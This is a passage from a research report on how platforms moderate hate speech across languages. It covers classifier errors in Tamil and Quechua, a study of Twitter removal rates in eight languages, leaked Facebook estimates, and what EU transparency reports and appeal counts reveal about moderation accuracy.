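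Annotators can introduce both kinds of error. In India, "shuttlecock" is an insult for Muslim women who wear a burqa, and an annotator who doesn't know this will mark the post as harmless. To save work, researchers sometimes use an existing tool to choose which posts to label, but a Swahili researcher found that Google's Perspective classifier applied American standards to Kenyan posts. It missed "dawg", which is friendly in the United States but disrespectful in Kenya, and treated "fat" as an insult even where people use it as praise.

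Dialect differences can also cause both over-removal and under-removal. The classifier may remove Tanzanian posts about friends if Kenyans label *shoga* as an insult, or miss abuse of gay Kenyans if Tanzanians label it as harmless. Most training methods require a single label for each post, so developers have to discard one of the two readings or record which country the post came from.

Mixed languages and unusual spellings mostly lead to under-removal. Tamil speakers often write in Tanglish, a mix of Tamil and English in Latin letters. Language-identification software confuses it with mixtures of English and Kannada or Telugu, so a post may go to the wrong tool or reviewer. Meta relies on the same kind of identification to route Arabic posts by dialect.

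Before training a classifier, developers often convert words to a standard spelling, such as "baaaad" to "bad". In Tamil, *amma* means "mother" and *ama* means "yes", but people stretch both into *aammaa*. If the software changes an insult about someone's mother into "yes", the classifier can no longer detect it. Some users also misspell words on purpose. One interviewee described people reversing the letters of the Tamil word for "dog" so that readers would understand the insult but the software would not detect it.

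Other cleaning steps were designed for English. One of them, stemming, reduces words to their roots, so "beautiful" and "beautify" both become "beauty". In Tamil, stemming can turn a word for "nipples", which is common in sexual harassment, into one meaning "sprout", and the classifier then misses the harassment.

Newer language models generally skip stemming but still divide words into pieces called tokens, often by grouping the letters that most frequently appear together. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma* ("they will definitely speak") consists of *rima* (speak), *nqa* (future) and *kuma* (emphasis). Because little Quechua text is available, the software can split the word in the wrong places, and the model is then trained on meaningless fragments. A Quechua linguist reported significantly better results from software that divides words by grammar, but the paper gives no figures.

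Translation can cause both over-removal and under-removal, but the experts' example suggests under-removal. Kenyan researchers found that Google Translate handled outdated forms of Sheng, the fast-changing slang of Nairobi's youth, better than newer ones such as Shembeteng, so the translation may lose a new insult. Some human reviewers of Tamil posts have the same problem because they see only a machine translation into English and are not told the original language.

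Faulty processing tends to make classifiers miss offensive words, while bad labels and biased text can also make them treat ordinary words as offensive. The experts urged companies to favour high recall for hate speech. Without a better classifier, that would add to the removals many Tamil speakers already complain about.

### Scarce data or company priorities

Platform employees told CDT that moderation tools for these languages are hard and expensive to build because so little training data and research exist. Word structure makes the shortage worse in Tamil and Quechua, which add many endings to a single root. If a root has 1,000 forms and appears 5,000 times in the training text, each form appears only five times on average.

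Shahid and colleagues reply that companies help create the shortage of data. A former Meta employee told them that its safety team put the United States first because these companies earn most of their revenue in Western markets. They also cite a 2021 report that 87% of Meta's spending on fighting misinformation went to the United States, home to about 10% of its users. Small developers said that large companies wanted their tools and data only if they were free, and a Quechua linguist said that Google had proposed unpaid work. Companies benefit from blaming a lack of data, but these developers would also benefit if companies spent more.

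The most specific evidence about company priorities comes from a policy employee at an American platform. After the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, critics said that the company had no hate speech classifiers for Tamil or Sinhala, the country's two main languages. According to the employee, the company then deployed an internal tool called Green Lantern, which curbed hate speech in both. The employee wondered whether the company had lacked resources or had been unwilling to use them. But this is one anonymous account, and the employee thought, but was not sure, that Green Lantern was a classifier. The company may also have had a good reason not to deploy it earlier. Meta, for example, kept its Hebrew classifier switched off for Instagram comments because it lacked data.

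The two explanations overlap, because platforms already hold huge numbers of posts and mainly lack labels, which cost money. Priorities seem the more likely explanation for Tamil, which has about 80 million speakers and an active research community. Volunteers have published a free list of more than 600 slurs in Indian languages, including Tamil. Quechua has about ten million speakers, several very different varieties and no settled spelling. People mostly speak it rather than write it, so even a generous budget might not produce enough text quickly.

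To separate the causes, researchers could take a model trained on equal amounts of English, Tamil and Quechua text, then train it further on equal numbers of posts labelled by native speakers, adding more posts in stages. If the error rate in Tamil fell to the English level, the main obstacle would be the cost of collecting text and labels. If it stayed higher, the cause would be the language's structure or a model design that suits English better. Repeating the test with software that splits words into their grammatical parts would help distinguish between those two explanations.

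A simpler comparison is with Finnish, which also builds long words from many parts but whose five million or so speakers live in a rich country. If platforms moderate Finnish well, word structure alone can't explain their failures in Tamil. Companies could settle more of the dispute by publishing what they spend on each language and when they built, tested and switched on each classifier. If a classifier passed its tests but stayed off until a crisis, a lack of data would not explain the delay.

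## How much hate speech was removed: one day of Twitter in eight languages

A team led by Manuel Tonneau at the University of Oxford measured what share of hate speech Twitter, now called X, removes by drawing a random sample of tweets and checking five months later which were gone. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* covers eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. About four-fifths of the hateful tweets were still online.

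### From 375 million tweets to 706 hateful ones

The team started with all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, captured about ten minutes after posting. It drew 30,000 original tweets at random in each of Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. To study what users see, it drew another 15,000 per language, with each tweet's chance of selection proportional to the likes, replies and shares it had already received. Similar samples from users in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States brought the total to 540,000 tweets.

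Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's rules, which forbade attacks on people for characteristics such as race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation. They labelled other insults and swearing as offensive but permitted. The labellers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50 overall and 0.43 in Arabic. In Chala's Ethiopian test, kappa was 0.97, which suggests that random tweets are much harder to judge than posts selected for a test. After the labelling, Tonneau checked every tweet that a labeller had marked as hateful, so one person's judgement affected the labels in all eight languages.

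On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 0.025% threatened or called for violence. Hateful tweets were most common in French (0.60%) and least common in Portuguese (0.11%). Someone who reads 200 tweets a day would see about one hateful tweet every day in Turkish, every two days in Arabic and every four days in Indonesian.

These figures depend heavily on the definition of hate speech. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied the same day of Twitter and found an average hate speech rate of 0.7%, with 1.0% in German instead of 0.25%. It also counted attacks on political groups, such as calling the Greens vermin, which made up two-thirds of the German hate speech.

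### What had gone after five months

In February 2023 the team looked up each tweet again and counted it as removed if Twitter had suspended the account or the tweet had been deleted. The table covers the random samples.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Gone | Account suspended | Tweet deleted by Twitter or the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 76 | 22.4% | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24.3% | 16.2% | 8.1% |
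| Turkish | 151 | 23.2% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| English | 58 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 13.8% |
| French | 181 | 19.9% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| German | 74 | 16.2% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Spanish | 97 | 17.5% | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9.4% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| All eight | 706 | 20.4% | 8.6% | 11.8% |

Twitter's data do not show who deleted a tweet, so the 20.4% includes tweets that users took down themselves. Only Twitter can suspend an account, but it may have done so for something else the user posted. Human Rights Myanmar also could not tell who had deleted the Burmese posts it monitored, and its sample was not random.

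Non-hateful tweets also disappear, so the more useful measure is how much more likely hateful tweets were to disappear than other tweets. After adjusting for language and a few features of the tweet, the difference was 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 5.6. By that estimate, about 126 of the 144 missing hateful tweets would have disappeared even if they had not been hateful.

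Twitter removed scams and adult content much more often than hate speech. When all the categories were compared together, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be removed than neutral tweets and adult content 17 points more likely, while hate speech was removed at nearly the same rate as neutral tweets. Adult content was removed more often in Turkish (72%) and Arabic (59%) than in English (30%). But Twitter removed scams and adult content almost entirely by suspending accounts, and software can often recognise a spam account by its behaviour without analysing what it posts. The comparison shows that Twitter could enforce rules in Arabic and Turkish, but not that hate speech would have been as easy to find.

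Of the 60 violent hateful tweets, 12 (20%) were gone, the same share as for hate speech in general. Hateful tweets with more engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear.

The old moderation team had about a month to act on these tweets before Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. That team had also left up any tweet that was still online in February, unless the new owners had reinstated its author, and the researchers found no such case among the hateful tweets. The change of ownership therefore does not explain why the old team missed them, though the old management might have removed more of them later.

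The team could not see what Twitter had deleted in the first ten minutes. To check for such early removals, it searched the full collection for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all Jews, and found five genuine examples that had survived. The phrases were in English, French, German and Spanish, so the search did not test for early removals in Arabic, Indonesian or Turkish. The study also covers only text, not hateful images or videos.

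### Whether language made a difference

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between languages in how much more likely hateful tweets were to be removed than other tweets. But their samples were too small to reliably detect gaps of less than about 18 to 26 percentage points. Nine of the 37 hateful Indonesian tweets had been removed, which is consistent with a true rate between 13% and 40%. To reliably distinguish a removal rate of 20% in Arabic from 30% in English, they would have needed about 290 hateful tweets in each language. Finding that many in Arabic would have meant labelling about 116,000 random tweets instead of 30,000.

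For account suspensions, a joint test showed that the effect of posting hate speech varied by language, but the researchers could not attribute the variation to any one language. There was little room for a gap in removals, because Twitter hardly acted on hate speech in English and could not do much worse in Arabic. A platform that actively enforces its rules in English could still neglect other languages, so the Twitter result does not contradict the evidence that Facebook neglected them.

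The study's eight languages were chosen only from those with at least one public collection of labelled hate speech, which excluded the languages with the fewest resources. Thai and Tagalog each had more tweets that day than German, but neither was included. Arabic comes closest to this report's other cases, but the results do not separate its dialects.

The study also does not measure over-enforcement, although its suspension figures give reason to do so. By February 2023 Twitter had suspended 27% of the accounts in the random Arabic sample, compared with 11% in English and 5% in German. Among Arabic accounts that had posted hate speech, the share was 12%. Many of the other suspended accounts probably belonged to spammers. In a comparison group of users from all eight languages whose sampled tweet was harmless, 23% of the suspended users' other tweets were scams, compared with 0.2% for users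 who were not suspended. But nobody checked how many Arabic suspensions were mistakes. If one in twenty was, the sample would contain about 350 wrongly suspended users, compared with 59 hateful tweets that stayed up.

### Poor at deciding, better at ranking

The researchers also tested whether software could have found the hateful tweets. They tried popular open classifiers and Google's Perspective, and kept the best one for each language. They then tried GPT-5.1, a language model that OpenAI released after the tweets were collected.

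No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate speech but wrongly flagged so many other tweets that its precision was very low. This may be partly because it was instructed to count even subtle negativity towards a group as hate speech, whereas the human labellers looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. Newer models may do better.

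The researchers compared classifiers by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about the same as the prevalence of hate speech. The best tools scored 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.21 in Portuguese, 0.12 in German, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and Indonesian, and 0.02 in Turkish.

Tools performed worst in the three non-European languages, but they did little better in English than in Arabic, despite having far more English training data. In the 2024 paper, Tonneau and colleagues found that the amount of labelled data did not predict performance. Tools did better where the groups attacked in published datasets matched those attacked on Twitter, and the biggest mismatch was political hate speech. That mismatch cannot fully explain the English result, because the later study excluded political hate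 speech and the tools still scored only 0.11 in English.

Scores also tend to be lower where hate speech is rarer. A random ranking would score about 0.001 in Indonesian and 0.005 in Turkish. The best tool in Indonesian did about 65 times better than chance, while the best in Turkish, Perspective, did only about four times better. Perspective does not officially support Turkish.

Standard tests overstate how well these tools detect hate speech. Across the models and languages in the 2024 paper, average precision was 87% on artificial test sentences, 40% on published datasets and 9% on random tweets. Many false positives were tweets that were rude but not hateful, which made up 38% of the top 0.5% of scores in the later study. Others quoted hate speech, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". In Amharic, models also wrongly classified counterspeech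 as hate speech.

The scores are still useful for deciding which tweets people should review first. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If 0.29% of a million tweets were hateful, the 32,000 with the highest scores would include about 1,450 of the 2,900 hateful ones. Deleting all 32,000 would wrongly remove more than 30,000 tweets, but a person reviewing them would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random.

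### Why Arabic needs ten times as many reviewers as German

The researchers simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by their hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus their engagement in the first ten minutes, and reviewers work down the list. Each reviewer reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three reviewers read each tweet. The researchers measured success by the share of early engagement with hateful tweets that prompt removal would have prevented, using engagement as a proxy for how many people saw the tweets.

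Two-thirds of hateful tweets received no engagement in the first ten minutes, and the top 11% received 80% of the total, so reviewers can prevent most exposure by finding relatively few tweets. But the formula has a serious flaw because it gives any tweet with no engagement a combined score of zero. A threat sent as a reply to one person can therefore go to the bottom of the list, even if that person reads it.

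The researchers estimated from staffing figures X published in 2023 that its reviewers could prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across six languages. Almost all of the benefit was in English, French and German, with close to none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. X published no figures for Indonesian or Turkish.

About 1,000 reviewers were enough to greatly reduce hate speech in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many, mainly because it had far more tweets. The study's totals imply about 1.3 million original tweets in German that day and 12 million in Arabic. With three reviewers reading each tweet, 1,000 reviewers can check about 267,000 tweets a day, which is a fifth of the German tweets but only 2% of the Arabic ones. Covering a fifth of the Arabic tweets would take about 9,400 reviewers. The ranking was also weaker for Arabic, so even more reviewers are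 needed to read further down the list and find the same share of hate speech.

### Facebook's leaked estimates

Facebook employees estimated that their company removed an even smaller share of hate speech. The figures come from the documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* (2023), quotes several from a letter her lawyers sent to US regulators:

- Facebook deleted under 5% of hate speech worldwide, and earlier, more rigorous estimates were closer to 3%.
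- It acted on about 2% of hate speech, according to another document.
- It deleted about 0.6% of content that broke its rules on violence and incitement.
- In Afghanistan, its "action rate" for hate speech was 0.23%.

A data scientist who left Facebook in December 2020 also put the global figure below 5%, according to WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* (2021). An internal assessment of automated removals dates from March 2021, according to MyJoyOnline's *Facebook denies weak performance on hateful content*.

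The quoted passages do not explain how employees made the estimates. Kissane infers that Facebook had people label samples of posts, as it must to train classifiers, and used those samples to estimate the total amount of hate speech. If so, the method resembled the Twitter study's, but the sample sizes and languages are unpublished. Kissane notes that the lawyers chose passages that contradicted Facebook's public statements, so other employees may have disagreed.

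A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, objected that the 5% figure covered only automatic deletions, not posts that Facebook demoted or that human reviewers removed. The company declined to say what share it demoted, according to a Bloomberg report in Daily Maverick. Including human removals could raise the figure substantially, since a person may delete a post that software found. But Stone's objection fits poorly with the internal wording, which refers to "all of the hate speech" and puts the share Facebook missed at 95%.

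Facebook preferred to be judged on prevalence, which is hate speech's share of content views. Rosen reported in October 2021 that prevalence was 0.05%, down by almost half over the previous three quarters. This does not contradict the leaked estimates, because a platform can remove only 5% of its hate speech while the rest makes up a tiny share of views. Rosen's figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.29% on Twitter, which is a share of tweets.

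A global prevalence figure can also hide a high rate of hate speech in a small language. Suppose a language accounts for 0.1% of Facebook's views, and 2% of those views are of hate speech, 40 times the global rate. This would add only about 0.002 percentage points to the global figure. WIRED reported that Facebook did not publish prevalence by country or language.

The Afghan estimate is the only one of these that mainly concerns low-resource languages, but it is hard to interpret because, like the 77% figure for Arabic, it lacks a clear denominator. If "action rate" means the share of all hate speech that Facebook acted on, then the rate in Afghanistan was about a twentieth of the global estimate of 5%. It could also mean the share of user reports that led to action. Suppose users made 10,000 reports, only 500 of them about real hate speech, and Facebook acted only on 23 of those 500. The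 action rate would be 0.23%, but Facebook would have acted on 4.6% of the hate speech that users reported.

Afghans had trouble reporting hate speech on Facebook. According to an internal note, the reporting form was still partly in English, and the Pashto translation of "hate speech" did not seem accurate. WIRED dates the note to December 2020, while the US television station KVIA dates it to 13 January 2021. Facebook had not translated its hate speech rules into Pashto or Dari, Afghanistan's two main languages. It also had no list of Afghan slurs from which to build a filter, according to the AP story published by MPR News.

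### Spending or technical limits

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* attributes the hate speech left on Twitter to how the company allocated its resources, not to technical limits. This argument is strongest for English and German. In the simulation, preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in English would cost 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. In German it would cost about $21 million. Britain can fine a platform up to 10% of its revenue for failing to control illegal content, and Germany could at the time fine one up to €50 million.

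For all eight languages, the cost rises to 7.9% of revenue, or about $400 million. English, French and German account for only 2.1 percentage points of this, even though the study assumes reviewers earn $20 an hour in English and $4.53 in Arabic. British and EU fines do not cover what people in Egypt or Turkey post to each other, so they give a company little reason to pay for review in the most expensive languages. Using one reviewer per tweet instead of three would lower the estimate to 2.6% of revenue but would probably increase mistakes.

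Poor ranking by the software also raises the price of moderation, because more reviewers are needed to catch the same share of hate speech. In the 2024 paper, Tonneau and colleagues found that reading the top-scoring 10% of tweets would catch 70% to 90% of hate speech in most languages, but only 40% in Turkish. More money might also improve the Turkish software, but they did not test that.

The simulation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read, and it does not count harmless tweets they remove by mistake. If reviewers misjudged 5% of the harmless tweets among the 32,000 top-ranked ones in the earlier example, they would wrongly remove about 1,530, slightly more than the 1,450 hateful tweets they could catch. Errors on that scale are plausible when reviewers do not know the dialect, as the Arabic case showed. Facebook users already appealed hate speech removals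 more than any other type, according to Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020).

The leaked Facebook documents contain evidence for both explanations. The departing data scientist wrote that software was "not remotely close" to understanding what people mean, but also told the company, "We can afford it. Hire more people." Another employee doubted that the usual method of labelling 100,000 posts and training a classifier to delete at 95% precision would ever make much difference. According to the Arabic document, there was barely enough content to train and maintain even one Arabic classifier.

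Facebook's spending decisions made these difficulties worse. Daily Maverick reported that in 2019 the company was spending about $104 million a year, or 0.15% of its revenue, on reviewing hate speech, and that it shifted spending from reviewers to AI. Stone replied that human review is hard to expand and that the overall budget for fighting hate speech had stayed steady. Facebook also cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and took other steps that reduced complaints. According to The Wall Street Journal, quoted on Slashdot, this made its software look more successful in public statistics. The proactive rate rose in the same way in the Burmese example when reports fell sharply.

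According to a 2019 Facebook document, training a classifier for one more market required 4,000 manual reviews a day. Five people could do this at the reading speed assumed in the Twitter simulation, although long posts and videos would take longer. Seven languages received nearly 60% of the time Facebook spent on training for hate speech, and English alone received a quarter.

Human review may also be more affordable in a small language than the Arabic figures suggest, because there are fewer posts to review. Ten percent of one day's tweets that the 2024 paper could locate in Kenya came to 19,300. Having three people read each of these would take about 72 reviewers, not many more than the roughly 60 that Facebook had for Burmese in mid-2018. How much hate speech they found would depend on how well the tweets were ranked, and for many low-resource languages nobody has labelled the random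 sample needed to test a ranking.

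## What European transparency reports reveal by language

Platforms have rarely published error rates by language, so outsiders have had to estimate them from samples, leaks and test adverts. In the European Union, Article 15 of the DSA now requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools. Those with at least 45 million EU users must report every six months and break these indicators down by the 24 official EU languages.

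The DSA does not define accuracy, and platforms measured it in different ways. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared Instagram's DSA disclosures and found labels such as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate" for measures that were not equivalent. A later regulation names accuracy, precision and recall, and requires platforms to explain how they calculated each. It took effect on 1 July 2025, and platforms published the first reports in the new format in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

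### What eight platforms reported

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined these first reports, which cover the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. X covered seven and LinkedIn covered 22, although the paper also lists LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by country. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube wrongly reported by country instead of by language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

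The table shows each platform's overall accuracy, precision and recall. The last column is the prevalence calculated from those three figures, meaning the share of measured items that broke the rules. With prevalence *p*, precision *P* and recall *r*, the share of wrong decisions (1 − accuracy) is *p*[(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *P*)/*P*], which can be solved for *p*.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
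|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% at most |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% at most |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, adverts | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
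| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

If X and TikTok calculated all three figures on the same items, those items cannot have been a random sample of posts, because nearly everything on a social media platform is permitted. They more likely used content that software or users had already flagged. A hateful post that nobody noticed would then not count as a miss, so TikTok's 93.8% is weak evidence of how much forbidden content stays up. Snapchat's figures are inconsistent, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% require an accuracy of at least 89%.

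Facebook's and Instagram's figures are more believable because they imply that violations are rare. For every 100 violations, Facebook's tools caught 52, missed 48 and wrongly removed about two permitted posts. Misses outnumbered wrong removals by about 22 to one on Facebook and 12 to one on Instagram. People may have removed some of the missed posts later, and the ratios combine all EU languages. Even so, they provide a measure of under-enforcement that BSR found Meta lacked in 2022.

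YouTube's recall of 0.15% means that its tools caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in user content, compared with 9,996 of every 10,000 in adverts. Trujillo and colleagues doubt that the two figures are comparable. YouTube may have counted only videos that software removed without human involvement, in which case the 0.15% would measure how often people take part rather than how much YouTube misses.

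### Maltese, Irish, Latvian and Estonian

Before the new format, Meta's indicator for each language was the automation overturn rate, the share of automatically removed content that it later restored. The figures below cover the first half of 2025 and come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and the matching report for Instagram (Meta, 2025). The same reviewers serve both platforms.

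| Language | Overturn rate, Facebook | Overturn rate, Instagram | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 9.1% | 1 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 9.9% | 0 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 13.4% | 3 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 16.8% | 3 |
| English | 10.7% | 6.7% | 310 |
| German | 18.5% | 7.1% | 635 |

On Instagram, Meta reversed a larger share of automatic removals in each of the four small languages than in English or German. This pattern doesn't hold on Facebook, where Maltese has the highest reversal rate of all 24 languages but Irish and Estonian have lower rates than English.

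Across the 24 languages, the rates on one platform are almost unrelated to the rates on the other, with a correlation of about −0.14. The two platforms share their rules and moderation systems, so a language that was harder for Meta's software should have a high rate on both. The differences may have more to do with what people post on each platform and how often they appeal. Chance could also have a large effect on the rates for the smallest languages. Meta does not publish the number of automatic removals in each language, and 20 restored posts out of 81 would be enough to produce the Maltese figure.

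Meta warns that some restored posts had not been removed in error, and that some errors never lead to a restored post. Meta has no Irish-speaking reviewer, so its Irish rate could be low either because its software makes few mistakes in Irish or because nobody there can recognise them.

The reviewer numbers are easier to interpret. Two-thirds of the 7,932 reviewers work in Spanish or Portuguese, and many of them also cover Latin America. Facebook had about 1.1 million monthly users in Latvia, or some 370,000 per Latvian-speaking reviewer, compared with about 58,000 per German-speaking reviewer in Germany and Austria combined. By this crude measure, Latvian had fewer reviewers per user than Burmese did in mid-2018. Meta also has around 4,600 reviewers for content that requires no language skills, such as nudity, but they can't judge a threat in Latvian. A single Maltese-speaking reviewer working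 40 hours a week leaves more than three-quarters of the week uncovered.

Other platforms have similar gaps. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish, Euronews reported. Two years later its total had fallen to 3,738, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). In its report for April to September 2025, X listed 1,275 moderators worldwide, of whom 1,117 had English as their primary working language and 69 German. One moderator could work in Latvian and one in Irish as a secondary language, and X listed nobody for Maltese or Estonian.

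### The languages that nobody has to report

Arabic, Amharic, Somali and Burmese are not official EU languages, so platforms do not have to publish error rates for them. The DSA still protects Arabic speakers in Germany and Somali speakers in Sweden, but the language tables do not list their posts separately. Meta mentions additional reviewers for EU content in other languages without saying how many there are or which languages they know. Country-level figures do not show the error rates for these languages either, because they combine Somali posts in Sweden with all other posts there. Snapchat explained that it reported by country because it does not generally track the language of a post.

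The DSA's other main data source, a public database of moderation decisions, has the same gap. Whenever a platform restricts a post, it must send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" for the database. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied sent 630 million statements in six months. The statements describe the decision but omit the post and seldom record its language, so researchers cannot count how many Arabic posts were removed under terrorism rules. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) faced the same limitation when they analysed 439 million statements for *Trading nuance for scale*.

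The database is also unreliable as a check on the reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative and under its own rules, but the database contained only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet marked no statements as fully automated.

Outside the EU, platforms publish even less by language. Meta gives precision only as a worldwide average for each platform. TikTok publishes removal totals by country, but as in the Kenyan example, these don't measure over-removal or under-removal. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists the reports that national laws require the company to publish, including ones for India, Türkiye, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan. It lists none for Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar or any Arab country.

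### Why appeals are a poor estimate

Platforms already know how many removals they reversed after an appeal, and this count of mistakes could cover every language. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested about 165 million decisions on content and accounts in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them.

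Dividing reversals by removals gives the error rate only if everyone whose post was wrongly removed appeals and wins. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts in German and 10,000 in Somali, and 1,000 of the removals in each language are wrong. In German, half of the affected users appeal and reviewers accept 80% of their appeals, which gives 400 reversals. In Somali, 5% of the affected users appeal and reviewers accept half of their appeals, which gives 25. The reversal rate is 4% in German and 0.25% in Somali, although 10% of removals are wrong in both languages.

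In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook warned that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". Davy quotes this warning in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* and traces the DSA's choice of statistics to the Commission's 2020 consultation, in which the Commission asked companies what they already published voluntarily. The final list of required figures closely resembles the options in that questionnaire. Davy, a former data scientist in trust and safety, argues that counts of removals and appeals cannot replace human judgements on a sample of posts.

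### Why appeals are a sound minimum

Reversals can still show the minimum number of mistakes a platform has made. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper by three Meta employees, works out the implications.

Let *D* be the automatic removals in a defined group, such as hate speech removals in one language over three months. Let *F* be the number of those removals that were wrong under the platform's rules, and *R* the number that the platform reversed on appeal. If every reversal corrects a real mistake in that group, *R* cannot be larger than *F*, no matter who appeals or why. If few people appeal, *R* falls further below *F* but is still a valid minimum for it. In the example above, the platform made at least 400 mistakes in German and at least 25 in Somali.

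Some reversals do not correct mistakes, because a reviewer may wrongly accept an appeal or restore a post as a gesture of goodwill. If a share ε of reversals is of this kind, the minimum becomes:

*F* ≥ (1 − ε)*R*

Agarwal and colleagues apply this to a platform that promised to get at most 3% of its removals wrong. It removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals (4.7%) on appeal. The target allowed 30,000 errors, so the platform has missed it unless at least 17,000 of the reversals, or about 36.2%, were themselves mistaken.

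The finding can also come early, because the platform passes 30,000 reversals when about 64% of the eventual 47,000 have arrived. Later appeals cannot lower the total.

The share of removed posts that were later restored can be calculated accurately only if both counts cover the same removals. Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 do not, because Meta counted restored posts by the date it restored them, and it had removed some of them in earlier periods. The percentages here are therefore rough. Meta removed 23.8 million ordinary posts from Facebook in the EU and restored 786,000 after complaints, or 3.3%. Under its dangerous organisations policy, which was behind many of the disputed Arabic removals, it removed 511,000 and restored 35,000, or 6.9%.

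Even if the counts matched, nobody could say that Meta had missed a target, because the DSA requires platforms only to disclose what happened, not to set targets in advance. A platform can also define accuracy as the share of removals that nobody successfully appealed, as Meta in effect did with its overturn rate. Appeals then cannot serve as an independent check on the figure, because it is calculated from them, and the platform can improve it by granting fewer appeals.

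Another possible check compares appeals with a platform's published precision. Facebook's 96% for the second half of 2025 implies that 4% of automatic removals were wrong, yet in the first half Meta restored at least 5.9% in every official language. Agarwal and colleagues show that such a mismatch is not evidence of poor moderation. If an audit measures precision correctly, genuine reversals cannot exceed the errors implied by that precision, however many errors there are. An excess therefore points to a faulty audit or to figures that cover different content. In Facebook's case, the periods differ, and the overall precision may include spam and images that belong to no language.

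### The matching minimum for missed posts

User reports provide a similar minimum for under-enforcement. Let *C* be the number of posts that a platform left up and then removed after a user report, having accepted that they broke the rules all along. The platform missed at least *C* violations. If a share δ of these later removals were mistaken, it missed at least (1 − δ)*C*. With *T* correct removals, this sets a ceiling on recall:

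Recall ≤ *T* ÷ (*T* + (1 − δ)*C*)

Suppose the platform with 1,000,000 removals also confirms 140,000 misses. Even if all its removals were correct and it missed nothing else, its recall would be only 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 87.7%. If the 47,000 reversals corrected real mistakes, that maximum falls to 87.2%. If the platform had promised to catch 95% of violations, these counts would be enough to show that it had failed, without sampling any posts.

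This calculation needs a complete count of removals. If the platform leaves out hate speech deleted by a separate system, the ceiling will be too low and the platform will look worse than it is.

The ceiling can be well above actual recall, as Facebook's figures show. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed about 190,000 posts after users challenged its initial refusal to act on their reports. Set against 23.8 million removals, this gives a ceiling of about 99%. In the next six months, Facebook put the recall of its automated tools at 52%. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the ceiling also counts removals by people and leaves out posts that Meta removed after the first report. But most of the gap probably comes from violations that nobody reported, or that nobody pursued after Meta refused to act.

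### When few people appeal or report

Both minimums are least informative in the languages where outsiders most need them. In the Somali example, 10% of removals were wrong. At least 30% of the affected users would have had to appeal and win to reveal that the platform had exceeded a 3% budget, but only 2.5% did. Among the Arabic speakers in Magdy and colleagues' survey, few who appealed succeeded, and many people who wrote to Human Rights Watch could not appeal at all.

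User reports have the same weakness. If the earlier system, which removes 10 of 1,000 violations, removes two more because of user reports, the ceiling on its recall is 10 ÷ 12, or 83%, while its true recall is 1%.

The platform must also recognise a mistake before it can count it. If the software misclassifies a phrase and reviewers make the same mistake, they reject valid appeals and reports, and both counts stay low. Every reviewer had agreed with the removal of the Burmese post about China, so it would never have counted as an error without the Oversight Board.

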